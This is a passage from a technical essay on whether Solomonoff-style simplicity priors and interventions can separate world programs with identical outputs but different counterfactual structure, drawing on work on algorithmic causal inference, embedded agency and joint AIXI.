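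In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept this point about priors but still defend Solomonoff's method. They favour programs that are short given all the information a reasoner already has, including any software it can call, rather than programs that are simple in an absolute sense. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the reasoner lacks.

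This theorem is about prediction errors, and neither COPY nor TWO-SOURCE makes any on this sequence. The approach could also favour either program, depending on the reasoner's software library. If the library contained TWO-SOURCE but not COPY, a very short command could run TWO-SOURCE, while COPY would have to be written out in full.

McQueen and Müller suggest a test in their debate about algorithmic idealism, a theory in which Solomonoff-style probabilities determine what an observer will experience next. A statistical claim belongs to the theory only if it holds for every choice of universal machine. Many predictions about long sequences pass this test, but the preference for COPY fails because the swap reverses it.

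Averaging over all universal machines instead of choosing one still requires choosing weights for them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this averaging gives the same class of priors as before. A natural choice of machine would need some other justification.

### Preferring a program without evidence for it

A Solomonoff reasoner whose machine makes COPY three bits shorter than TWO-SOURCE gives COPY eight times the weight. If these were the only programs consistent with the observations, it would assign a probability of 8/9 to the claim that flipping X would have changed the printed bit, and would bet accordingly.

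Suppose the reasoner starts with COPY, TWO-SOURCE and COIN, with the lengths given earlier. Before any observations, the probability of COPY is about one in a million. After 1,000 bits, it is almost exactly 8/9. The data have made COPY far more probable, so they may seem to support the claim that Y copies X.

But the probability of TWO-SOURCE has grown by the same factor, about 930,000, from roughly one in eight million to 1/9. The data count heavily against COIN and in favour of either COPY or TWO-SOURCE being true. They don't favour COPY over TWO-SOURCE, because both programs give them the same probability, so the odds of 8 to 1 come entirely from the lengths of the programs.

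A second reasoner, using the machine with the two codewords swapped, could observe the same 1,000 bits. It would make the same predictions as the first at every step, but would end up giving TWO-SOURCE a probability of 8/9. Both would have followed Solomonoff's rule correctly. To keep what it had learned separate from what its prior assumed, each could report the combined probability of COPY and TWO-SOURCE, and then state how its prior divides that probability between them.

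## Whether simplicity favours one counterfactual structure

Swapping two codewords reversed a preference for COPY over TWO-SOURCE because the two programs differ by only 3 bits. Other world programs that fit the same observations differ by thousands of bits, and a universal machine would need thousands of bits of special provisions built into it to reverse a preference that large. A simplicity prior is therefore more than an arbitrary way of breaking ties between counterfactual structures.

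### Laws and recordings

In one example world, history is a row of bits. Each new bit is 1 if the bits 3 and 20 steps earlier differ, and 0 if they are the same. Unless the 20 starting bits are all 0, the row looks like a series of coin tosses and repeats only after 1,048,575 steps. The program LAW applies this rule and prints each bit. We will take LAW to be 80 bits long, including the 20 starting bits.

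The program RECORDING contains a list of the bits and prints them in order, without using the rule. For a history of n bits, it is therefore about n bits long, plus perhaps 20 for the instructions. The two programs have different counterfactual structures. If someone flips the bit at step 50, LAW also changes the bits at steps 53 and 56 and, in the long run, about half of all later bits. RECORDING changes no other bits, because it takes each one from the list.

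Each new observation makes RECORDING one bit longer and leaves LAW the same length, so the odds in favour of LAW keep doubling. This seems to give the reasoner strong reason to believe that later bits depend on earlier ones.

The argument assumes that the list takes n bits to specify. A universal machine could have the first 10,000 bits built in, so that a short command printed them. RECORDING would then be very short up to step 10,000, but after that it would need one more bit per step. A built-in list that never ran out would have to come from a rule, because a machine has a finite description. Building in a finite list therefore only delays the growth of the margin.

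The argument also relies on the false assumption that a program without LAW's counterfactuals must contain the full history. COMPUTED-REPLAY applies LAW's rule in a private workspace, writes each result to a list, and sets the bits of the history from that list. It can do this one step at a time, so it doesn't need to contain the history's length. Suppose the extra instructions take 20 bits.

| Program | Length for n = 100 | Length for n = 10,000 | What changes if someone flips bit 50 |
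|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | 80 | 80 | bit 50 and many later bits |
| RECORDING | 120 | 10,020 | only bit 50 |
| COMPUTED-REPLAY | 100 | 100 | only bit 50 |

After 100 observations, the odds of LAW against RECORDING are 2⁴⁰ to 1, and after 10,000 they are 2⁹⁹⁴⁰ to 1. The odds of LAW against COMPUTED-REPLAY are the same after both, at 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

In both RECORDING and COMPUTED-REPLAY, flipping any bit of the history would change nothing else. The reasoner therefore has to add their weights to find the probability that a flip would change nothing else. After 10,000 observations, almost all of that combined weight belongs to COMPUTED-REPLAY. The data count heavily against RECORDING, which stores the history bit by bit, but not against the counterfactual structure it shares with COMPUTED-REPLAY.

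A million to one is still a strong preference, but it depends on the machine. Some machines might store every result and read it back by default. COMPUTED-REPLAY would then need no extra instructions, and LAW would need some to switch the storage off.

The workspace of COMPUTED-REPLAY also contains a copy of the chain of bits that the program seems to remove, each computed from earlier ones exactly as in LAW. If the variable correspondence matches LAW's bits with the bits in the workspace, the disagreement disappears, as it did when we matched X in COPY with R in TWO-SOURCE.

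### Mechanisms that share no information

Another argument for simplicity comes from research on telling causes from effects. Suppose researchers have many independent measurements of two variables, X and Y. They can describe the data using the probabilities of X, P(X), and the probabilities of Y for each value of X, P(Y|X), or equally well using P(Y) and P(X|Y). *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) explains that both causal directions belong to the same Markov equivalence class, a set of causal diagrams that such data can't distinguish without further assumptions.

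Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose choosing between the directions by the length of their descriptions. They use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Their postulate is that the mechanisms in the true causal diagram share no information, so the shortest description of all the probabilities consists of a separate shortest description of each mechanism. If X causes Y, then, up to a constant:

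K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X))

The description in the other direction also determines P(X,Y), so it can't be shorter than K(P(X,Y)) by more than a constant. This gives the inequality:

K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect|cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause|effect))

The main example could describe a heater and a thermometer. The heater is on half the time, at random. The thermometer's readings follow a bell curve whose average is lower when the heater is off but whose width stays the same. Three numbers describe the readings: the midpoint between the two averages, the distance from the midpoint to either average, and the width of the curves. Suppose each number takes 20 bits and none helps describe the others.

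| Direction | Description of the first variable | Description of the second, given the first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater causes reading | on half the time: about 0 bits | two bell curves: 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Reading causes heater | a curve with two humps: 60 bits | an S-shaped curve for the chance that the heater is on: 40 bits | 100 bits |

The S-shaped curve takes 40 bits, about 20 each for its midpoint and its steepness. But its midpoint matches that of the readings, and its steepness equals the distance divided by the square of the width. If the readings controlled the heater, two separate mechanisms would match exactly by coincidence. Changing the S-shaped curve's midpoint or steepness alone would produce data that no longer formed two bell curves. Janzing and Schölkopf reject this direction because of that coincidence, without needing to examine the other. If both directions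 involve such a coincidence, they conclude that some other structure is responsible, such as a hidden common cause.

The argument requires a separate description of each mechanism, but a Solomonoff prior doesn't. A program could draw a reading from the two-humped curve, calculate the S-shaped curve from the same three numbers, and use that curve to decide whether the heater is on. If the calculation takes 15 bits, this program is 75 bits long instead of 100. It gives all the data the same probabilities as the 60-bit program in which the heater comes first, but setting the reading changes the heater only in the 75-bit program. The 15-bit gap stays the same however many readings the reasoner collects. Like COMPUTED-REPLAY, the longer program calculates what the other would do and then produces the result in a different order.

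Janzing and Schölkopf prove that, even with separate descriptions, the total length for one direction is never more than about twice the total for the other. If the true mechanisms take 60 bits to describe, the wrong direction can take at most about 60 bits more, however many measurements there are.

The preference for one direction therefore comes from the assumption that mechanisms are independent. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that compression isn't enough without this assumption, because describing one object and then a second, given the shortest description of the first, takes the same number of bits in either order, up to a constant. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) restates that, under independence, no other mechanism helps to compress a variable's value once we have its direct causes and its own mechanism. Janzing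 and Schölkopf treat independence as a first principle, because deriving it from their account of causation would be circular.

### Evidence that mechanisms are independent

The assumption has some empirical support. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023) build causal assumptions into the prior of a Bayesian model, which lets it prefer one of two causal directions even when they are Markov equivalent. Their method outperformed earlier ones on a wide range of benchmark datasets. Maximum-likelihood methods compare only the best fit in each direction, and flexible models can often fit the data equally well in both. A Bayesian comparison averages the fit over all of a model's parameter settings, so a direction becomes less probable if it fits only when its mechanisms happen to match.

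Other methods measure compression directly. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, so *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) replaces it with a computable measure based on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the shortest combined description of model and data. These methods also need assumptions. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause, and notes that research on pairs of variables often makes strict assumptions about the mechanisms.

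Success on real data is evidence that many mechanisms in our world are independent, but only because researchers can check the answers another way, such as by experiment or from knowledge of how the variables work. A reasoner cannot check its preferences between world programs in the same way, because it has no collection of whole worlds with known causal structures.

Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, ask what compression can achieve without assumptions strong enough to identify the true causes. They imagine data on physical health and sleep quality from several countries. Suppose there are ten countries, each needs 30 bits for its own health probabilities, and the same 50-bit rule predicts sleep from health in all of them. Describing health first takes 10 × 30 + 50 = 350 bits. Describing sleep first may require a different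 rule for each country, for a total of 10 × 30 + 10 × 50 = 800 bits if the parts were the same size. Each further country would widen the gap by 50 bits.

This margin grows with the data only when the competing program stores every rule separately. A program could instead store the 350-bit description, calculate each country's reversed rule from it, and then generate sleep before health. The calculation is the same for every country, so it adds a fixed number of bits. Wendong and colleagues prove that compression favours the reusable rule on some computers of a restricted kind, and they list the choice of computer as the subjective part of their method. In their framework, causal direction is a property of the program that compression selects, and there is no well-defined true direction for it to match.

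They also describe two models with identical inputs and outputs. One stores a neural network once and uses it in two contexts, while the other uses a more complicated network for both. The models fit the data equally well, but can be distinguished by their lengths. The same is true of COPY and TWO-SOURCE, except that neither repeats anything long. COPY reuses the value of X, and TWO-SOURCE reuses the rule g.

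### Testing the principle on a single history

The methods for pairs of variables compare "X causes Y" with "Y causes X", so they don't apply to TWO-SOURCE, where g is a common cause of X and Y. They also can't be used to determine a direction in COPY. If a coin toss determines X, and Y copies X, then each variable equals 1 with probability 1/2 and the two are always equal, so the descriptions in the two directions have the same length.

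Janzing and Schölkopf also have a version of their theory for single objects, which needs no probabilities. It uses the information that two strings, x and y, share:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This is the number of bits saved by describing the strings together. If it is well above 0, a reasoner using the theory infers that one string influenced the other or that something else influenced both.

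Long matching strings don't always share much information. Suppose two people each write down the same string x, the first 1,000 bits of π in binary. A short program generates x, so K(x) is small, and the match is weak evidence of collusion because the two people could easily have chosen x independently. The same is true of X and Y when g(t) is 1 at every multiple of 3. However long they match, they share only the few bits needed to describe the pattern and its length, so under the theory the match is little evidence of any causal link between them.

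The result is different if a bit U arrives from outside at each step and the bits look like coin tosses. After 10,000 steps, X and Y share about 10,000 bits of information. A program would need about 20,000 bits to store X and Y as two separate lists, but only about 10,000 if it linked them. Simplicity therefore strongly favours a program that links X and Y, but both COPY and TWO-SOURCE do this.

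The theory's finer tests don't separate COPY from TWO-SOURCE either. COPY requires that U add no information about Y once X is known, and TWO-SOURCE requires that X add none once U is known. Both conditions hold because U, X and Y are all the same string.

Background knowledge also affects what counts as a link. The genomes of two unrelated people have much in common because both people are human. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest taking a description of the human genome as background information, so that only further similarities count as evidence of kinship. Similarly, if a reasoner takes g as background, the match between X and Y needs no further explanation, even when g is complicated.

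*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) applies the principle to deterministic physics, where a system's starting state should share no information with the law that governs it. A reasoner could use this version to reject a world program whose starting state looked tailored to the law, but not to choose between COPY and TWO-SOURCE, which start in the same way and contain the same g.

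### The search for a natural machine

A small difference in length could still matter if one universal machine were the right one for measuring it. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looks for a way to identify natural machines. The paper begins with a string of a million coin tosses, to which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A second universal machine favours the string, much as the machine with the seven-bit test favoured TWO-SOURCE. It prints the string if its input is 0, and runs the ordinary machine if its input starts with 1.

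The second machine seems unnatural, and Müller proposes that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The second machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary one needs the million-bit string as part of its input to imitate the second.

Müller turns this idea into a random walk. We start with any universal machine and give it one random bit. After reading the bit, it may treat the rest of its input as a different machine would, so we count this as a step to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, these shares could serve as the machines' weights. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give a prior that didn't depend on choosing one of them.

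The method fails because the walk can leave a machine and never return to it. Müller proves this with an infinite series of universal machines. The first machine reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If all the bits are 0, the machine then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of moving on is 1/2 from the first machine, 3/4 from the second and 7/8 from the third. The product of these chances over the whole series is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least that chance of following the series forever. As a result, the long-run share of every machine is zero.

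The walk does converge for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set switches to the same universal machine whenever a certain word appears in its input. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, and the weights depend on that choice.

A more general obstacle is that if a set of machines works, we can relabel all their outputs with a reversible, computable code and get another set that works equally well. Relabelling amounts to describing the same objects in a different format, such as listing the velocities of a gas's particles before their positions rather than after. A string that was probable under the old labels may be improbable under the new ones, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either format. Müller concludes that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will meet the same problem.

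Even if this method had succeeded, it wouldn't have helped choose between COPY and TWO-SOURCE. It defines a computer by the output it gives for each input, so it treats two programs as the same if they differ only in how they reach that output. A prior over counterfactual structures would also have to handle different ways of naming the internal states, which the variable correspondence is supposed to settle.

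In a later defence, Ebtekar and colleagues favour programs that are short given everything a reasoner can already access. They represent this access as a universal machine connected to a store of background data. If the reasoner can use a more suitable machine, the store can include an interpreter for it, so the initial choice of machine matters little. They also argue that because molecules can form simple computing devices, natural processes more often produce functions that small circuits can compute than functions that need large ones. On this view, the natural measure of program length depends on which kinds of computation the physical world makes easy.

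This may be a good reason to expect some mechanisms inside a world more than others. If cables are cheap and radio receivers are expensive, a reasoner who sees two clocks showing the same time could reasonably expect a cable. But the prices depend on the laws and history of the world, which a world program is supposed to describe. Using the prices to set the prior weight of whole world programs assumes part of the answer. Sterkenburg objects more broadly that arguments for a most natural machine look very much like arguments for particular assumptions about the data. The reasoner would then have to defend those assumptions directly.

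### Which preferences survive a change of machine

Simplicity can still count heavily against a particular counterfactual structure if that structure takes many bits to describe. Suppose the program EXCEPTIONS prints the same bits as LAW but also contains a table of 10,000 entries, each determining whether flipping the bit at that step would also flip the next one. The program detects a flip by comparing each bit with a stored copy. If the entries look like coin tosses, the table takes 10,000 bits. Adding 100 bits for COMPUTED-REPLAY and 20 for using the table makes EXCEPTIONS 10,120 bits long, which is 10,040 more than LAW.

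Changing the machine is unlikely to reverse a margin of that size. If each of two machines can run the other's programs through an interpreter of at most c bits, switching machines changes the difference in length between the shortest versions of two programs by at most 2c bits. When c is 100, LAW keeps a lead of at least 9,840 bits over EXCEPTIONS, but it could lose its 20-bit lead over COMPUTED-REPLAY.

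However, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, each giving a version of EXCEPTIONS with weight 2⁻¹⁰¹²⁰. Together these versions weigh 2⁻¹²⁰, as much as a single 120-bit program, so LAW outweighs them all combined by only 40 bits. On almost any reasonable machine, the reasoner can be confident that a particular table is wrong, but its confidence that every table is wrong depends much more on the machine. Recordings also start with a large combined weight, but each observation rules out about half of those that remain, whereas observations never rule out any of the tables.

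The reasoner should test how secure a preference is by looking for the shortest program that has the rival counterfactual structure and fits the same observations. That program may run the favoured one internally and rearrange its results. If the question is about a whole group of similar rivals, the reasoner should also add up their weights. The table applies this test with c = 100, so a change of machine can shift a margin by up to 200 bits.

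| Comparison | Margin in bits | Grows with the data? | Could the change of machine reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY and TWO-SOURCE | 3 | no | yes |
| Heater first and reading first | 15 | no | yes |
| LAW and COMPUTED-REPLAY | 20 | no | yes |
| LAW and all versions of EXCEPTIONS | 40 | no | yes |
| LAW and one version of EXCEPTIONS | 10,040 | no | no |
| LAW and RECORDING, after 10,000 observations | 9,940 | yes | no |

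Finding one short rival shows that a margin is small. Showing that a margin is large is harder, because no general method can prove that a shorter rival doesn't exist. But counting arguments can show that a shorter rival is very unlikely. If coin tosses produced a table, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the table can output it is less than one in 500,000.

The test also depends on which machines the reasoner accepts, since these determine c. If the reasoner accepts every universal machine, c has no upper limit, and for each fixed margin in the table, some machine reverses it. LAW's margin over RECORDING grows with every observation, so it eventually exceeds the limit for any given pair of machines. But LAW's margin over COMPUTED-REPLAY, which has the same counterfactual structure as RECORDING, never grows.

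## Whether a reasoner inside the world can test the difference

So far the reasoner has only watched bits arrive. Scientists usually test whether one thing causes another by changing the first and seeing whether the second changes. If the reasoner could flip X, a single trial would show whether the world runs COPY or TWO-SOURCE.

### A device with two lights

Ortega (2011), in *Bayesian Causal Induction*, calculates how such a trial changes the probabilities of two hypotheses. A device has a green light and a red light, which usually agree. A switch can turn the green light on or off, or leave it alone. The first hypothesis is that green causes red. The green light comes on with probability 1/2, and the red light then matches it with probability 3/4. The second hypothesis is that red causes green, with the lights' roles swapped and the probabilities unchanged. Each hypothesis starts with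 a probability of 1/2.

Suppose nobody touches the switch and both lights come on. Each hypothesis gives this result a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so it doesn't favor either one. The two also match in the probability they give every other combination of lights, so years of watching would leave the odds at 1 to 1.

Suppose the experimenter turns the green light on, and the red light comes on too. If green causes red, the probability of this was 3/4. If red causes green, the switch overrides the rule for the green light, and the red light still comes on half the time. The probability that green causes red therefore rises to (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5. It would have fallen to 1/3 if the red light had stayed off. If the lights match in 75 of 100 such trials, the odds in favour of "green causes red" are roughly 480,000 to 1.

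The trial works only because the experimenter already knows that the switch acts directly on the green light and not on the red one. Ortega uses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" to describe this need for prior causal knowledge.

Ortega then uses a cable to connect the first device to a second one, which has a green spinner and a red spinner. If the experimenter assumes that both devices follow the same law, so that green causes red in both or red causes green in both, the trial with the lights also changes what the experimenter should believe about the spinners. The probability that the green spinner controls the red one rises to 3/5, although nobody has touched the spinners. If the experimenter treats all four combinations of laws as equally likely, that probability stays at 1/2. Ortega leaves open where such assumptions come from.

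### An experiment as part of the history

Ortega's experimenter stands outside the device, but an embedded reasoner is part of the world program it wants to test. Demski and Garrabrant's character Alexei can poke his video game and see what happens, while their other character, Emmy, "is the universe poking itself". When Emmy presses a switch, she is still following the world's rules, which produce her decision, the movement of her finger and the effect of the switch. Any world program that fits her observations must produce all of these too.

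COPY and TWO-SOURCE contain no reasoner, so we have to add one. Let H be 1 when the reasoner presses a button and 0 otherwise. The next three programs all compute H by simulating the reasoner, then set X to g(t) if H is 0 and to the opposite of g(t) if H is 1. They differ in how they set Y, which they then print.

- BUTTON-COPY sets Y := X.
- BUTTON-TWO-SOURCE sets Y := g(t).
- RELAY first stores the value meant for X in another variable, W. It then sets X := W and Y := W.

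The table gives the printed bit at step 3, when g(t) is 1.

| Program | If the reasoner presses the button | If someone outside the program flips X instead |
|---|---|---|
| BUTTON-COPY | 0 | 0 |
| BUTTON-TWO-SOURCE | 1 | 1 |
| RELAY | 0 | 1 |

If the reasoner presses the button and sees a 0, it can rule out BUTTON-TWO-SOURCE, which predicted a 1. This is progress, but the result rules out a program in the same way any other observation would.

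BUTTON-COPY and RELAY, however, print the same bits whatever the reasoner does. They differ in the same way as COPY and TWO-SOURCE: flipping X from outside changes what BUTTON-COPY prints but not what RELAY prints. More buttons wouldn't help the reasoner tell them apart, because whatever mixture of deliberate actions, dice rolls and accidents determines X, a version of RELAY can store the result in W and copy it into both X and Y. The extra variable makes the program only a few bits longer, however many experiments the reasoner runs.

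The two programs do agree about what the button does. If H had been 0 at step 3, W would have been 1 in RELAY, X would have been 1 in BUTTON-COPY, and both programs would have printed a 1. A reasoner who only wants to know when to press the button can therefore treat them as one hypothesis.

### One rule for many trials

Step 3 happens only once, so the reasoner must compare it with other steps. Suppose it presses the button at step 3 and sees a 0, then leaves the button alone at step 6 and sees a 1. To conclude that the press made the difference, it must assume that the same rule applies at both steps. For an embedded reasoner, an intervention is therefore a set of similar trials in which the cause took different values, plus the assumption that one rule governs them all.

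A Solomonoff reasoner has some grounds for this assumption, because one rule takes fewer bits to state than many. Suppose that in 100 trials the cause is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, and the effect always equals the cause. The program ONE-RULE states once that the effect copies the cause. Its rivals give each trial its own rule, chosen from four: copy the cause, reverse it, always 0, or always 1. Choosing among four rules takes 2 bits per trial, so each rival needs a 200-bit list, plus perhaps 20 bits of instructions for reading it.

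In every trial, two of the four rules fit what happened, so 2¹⁰⁰ lists survive. Each surviving rival is 220 bits longer than ONE-RULE, so it has 2⁻²²⁰ times the weight. The odds in favour of ONE-RULE against all of them combined are therefore 2¹²⁰ to 1, and they double with each further trial.

This partly answers Ortega's question. A program that states one law for both the lights and the spinners can be shorter than a program with a separate law for each. With only two devices, though, the saving may be a few bits, and the program with separate laws could be shorter on a different universal machine.

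How the reasoner chooses when to press also matters. Suppose it presses the button at every multiple of 6. The printed bit is then 1 at steps 3, 9, 15 and so on. A program in which the button has no effect on Y can match this by setting Y to 1 at odd multiples of 3, which takes very few extra bits. Now suppose the reasoner tosses a coin at each multiple of 3 to decide whether to press. A program in which Y has nothing to do with the button or the coin must store the results separately, which takes about 100 bits for 100 tosses. Coin tosses therefore give the reasoner a growing margin against such programs, but not against RELAY, which uses H to compute W.

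Demski and Garrabrant also find that experiments have to be unpredictable. They consider agents that occasionally take a random action to learn its consequences. If an agent can tell when it is about to do this, it may treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even unpredictable trials can mislead an agent. In one of their examples, an agent that sometimes acts at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a very good judge of character or can read the agent's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or sees it as a one-off, but an agent that stole as a matter of policy wouldn't get the job. The agent learns from its random trials what happens after an unexpected theft, and it would be wrong to expect the same result from a planned one.

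The argument from length also does not apply when a state never varies. Suppose a world contains a state K that has always been 1 and nothing in the world can change it. The rules "Y copies X" and "Y is 1 exactly when X and K are both 1" fit every trial equally well, and the small difference in their lengths never grows. The starting state of the world raises the same difficulty, since it occurs only once.

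### Estimating the results of an action not taken

The original AIXI treats its actions as inputs that reach the world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and percepts together, as one sequence, using a Solomonoff prior over whole histories. To judge an action a after a history h, it calculates the probability of each possible percept e:

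P(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(h, a, e) / Σ wᵢ pᵢ(h, a)

Here wᵢ is the starting weight of program i, and pᵢ is the probability that the program gives to a history. The sums run over all programs. A program counts towards the estimate only to the extent that it predicted the action.

Suppose three deterministic programs still match the observations up to step 9 and have weights of 16, 3 and 1. The reasoner wants to know which bit it will see if it doesn't press the button.

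| Program | Weight | What the reasoner does in it | Printed bit | Printed bit if the reasoner waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | presses | 0 | 1, after changing H inside A |
| B | 3 | waits | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | waits | 1 | 1 |

Joint AIXI estimates that the probability of a 1 after waiting is 1/4. It uses only B and C, because the reasoner doesn't wait in A, the program that fitted best. If the reasoner then presses the button, that action refutes both B and C, so the whole estimate came from false programs.

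The alternative is to change the action inside each program and leave the weights as they were. A and C then predict a 1, so a 1 has probability 17/20. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods. The first updates on the action as evidence about which universe the agent is in, while the second updates only on percepts. Neither method tests what would have happened. The second requires knowing what A would print if the reasoner waited, which never happens in A. The answer has to come from A's rules, and a program with the same history as A could have different rules.

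Programs that choose the action at random are less of a problem. A program that tosses a coin to decide whether the reasoner presses gives both actions a positive probability, so it contributes to both estimates. In a deterministic program, the reasoner takes only one action. If only deterministic programs remained and the reasoner took the same action in all of them, the estimate for any other action would be 0/0.

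Demski and Garrabrant point out that adding a little uncertainty makes the estimate well defined but not necessarily sensible. They imagine an agent that knows it always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane, so it expects going right to end badly, even if the right-hand path is safe.

### What an embedded agent can learn about its own actions

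Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's total prediction error can grow without limit, even when it only has to predict what follows the actions actually taken. Their example is what they call the simplest possible environment, in which each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the combined probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks to 0. The original AIXI, which gives separate weights to environments, keeps this probability above a fixed positive number. But no computer could generate the action sequences that cause joint AIXI to fail, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever choose them itself.

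Some programs stop printing, so the prior's probabilities for the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their total corrects this. With this correction, the probability the prior gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether anything similar holds for environments with randomness is an open problem.

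Joint AIXI has these difficulties because no program in its own prior behaves as it does. Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the true world isn't among a reasoner's hypotheses, its predictions may remain good while its conclusions about causes go wrong. Meulemans and colleagues address this problem with a reflective oracle, which Wyeth and Hutter think highly of. The programs it answers questions about can consult it too, which could easily lead to paradox. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print a 1, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering with a fair coin toss.

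With the oracle, the hypotheses include universes that contain the agent itself. The agent's predictions of both its percepts and its own actions then converge to the true probabilities. However, the oracle arbitrarily assigns probabilities to calculations that never finish. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative that avoids this drawback, but programs can consult it only a limited number of times per step, so an agent using it can't plan infinitely far ahead.

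Even after convergence, an agent can be wrong about actions it never takes. If it believes that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, it never departs, and so never observes anything that contradicts the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that no observation ever contradicts and under which each agent considers its own policy best.

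They also describe a case like COPY and TWO-SOURCE in which X is the agent's own move. Two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The agents care only about the current round and don't know at first that they are identical, but they always make the same move.

An agent could explain the matching moves by believing that its opponent runs the same program, which is a common cause, or that the environment copies its move and presents the copy as the opponent's. Suppose it gives one of these explanations an initial probability of α and otherwise expects an opponent with an unrelated policy. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from its prior would defect forever against an opponent that also defects forever. Under either explanation, both agents end up cooperating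 permanently if α is greater than m/(1 + m). If m is 0.1, this threshold is 1/11.

The copying explanation is false, because each agent chooses without seeing the other's current move. But an agent that accepts this explanation observes the same history and plays the same way as an agent that believes in the common cause, so it never discovers the mistake.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the common cause is the simpler explanation, since two identical agents take about half as many bits to describe as two different ones, while an environment that copies moves seems contrived. Wyeth and Hutter's example suggests otherwise, because an environment that repeats the agent's actions has a very short description. Which explanation is simpler depends on the universal machine and on how many bits each explanation needs to describe the rest of the world.

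### Opening the box

The reasoner might try to tell the programs apart by examining the mechanism itself. Suppose a program on a server answers requests over the internet. Someone who sees only the replies has to guess the program from its output, as a Solomonoff reasoner does. But the server is a physical machine, so an engineer can open the case and measure the voltages on its wires, which may rule out many programs that give the same replies.

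Reading the memory cells for X and Y won't show whether the server runs COPY or TWO-SOURCE, because both programs store the same values there. Other measurements might show the difference. TWO-SOURCE computes g(t) twice at each step, so the circuits involved should be active twice, unless a compiler has merged the two calculations. The engineer can also use a probe to hold the cell for X at 0 during step 3, before the program sets Y, and see whether the reply changes. This is a true intervention on the server's program, because the engineer and the probe aren't part of that program.

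They are part of the world, however. The oscilloscope readings join the reasoner's observation history, so a world program has to explain them too. The voltage in one cell may drive the voltage in the next, or some earlier state may drive both. The reasoner faces the same choice as between BUTTON-COPY and RELAY, at a lower level.

Suppose a sealed power supply puts 1 volt across a 1,000-ohm resistor, and a current of 1 milliamp flows. The supply might hold the voltage fixed, so that the voltage determines the current, or hold the current fixed, so that the current determines the voltage. The readings are the same either way, but replacing the resistor with a 2,000-ohm one shows which kind of supply it is. The current will fall to half a milliamp if the voltage is fixed, and the voltage will rise to 2 volts if the current is fixed.

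Opening the power supply may reveal a circuit that measures its own output and corrects it. We can then test which parts of the circuit drive which others by disconnecting a wire or replacing a component. The results raise questions about the electrons in each component, and physicists can test some of those too. Whenever we become able to manipulate a new state, we can run experiments on it, and these can rule out hypotheses that were consistent with the earlier evidence.

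The process ends only at states that nobody in the world can reach. If the W in RELAY were a voltage on a hidden wire, an engineer might find the wire and cut it. But W might affect nothing except X and Y, and it might be impossible to change X from inside the world without first changing W. No instrument could then detect W, because the world program also computes every instrument's reading, and nobody in the world can connect an instrument to whatever runs the program.

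## Whether a world program runs the reasoner's own computation

Some differences that no instrument can detect may determine whether the world contains the reasoner at all. If a reasoner decided to ignore all undetectable differences, such as the one between BUTTON-COPY and RELAY, it would ignore these too.

Suppose a simple reasoner watches a signal that is red or green at each step. It raises its left hand when the signal is red and its right hand when the signal is green. The world program LIVE computes the hand positions from the signal's colour. The replay program REPLAY sets both the signal and the hands from a stored record. The two programs produce the same history. But if someone changed the signal from red to green at step 5, the reasoner would raise its right hand in LIVE and still raise its left hand in REPLAY.

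Both programs run the reasoner's computation if that only requires passing through the right states. If it also requires the right counterfactuals, only LIVE runs it, and REPLAY contains something more like a recording of the reasoner. A replay program could avoid storing the record by computing it in a private workspace, which takes only a few extra bits, but the workspace would then run the reasoner's computation.

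### Finding a computation in a rock

In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of states) if we may match the object's states to the machine's however we like. The push-button lamp described earlier went through the states OFF, ON, ON, OFF, ON. A rock that cools from 20.5 degrees to 20.4, 20.3, 20.2 and 20.1 goes through the same states if we count 20.5 and 20.2 degrees as OFF and the other temperatures as ON. We can match a rock's states to a recorded run of a reasoner in the same way, provided that the rock never returns to an earlier state.

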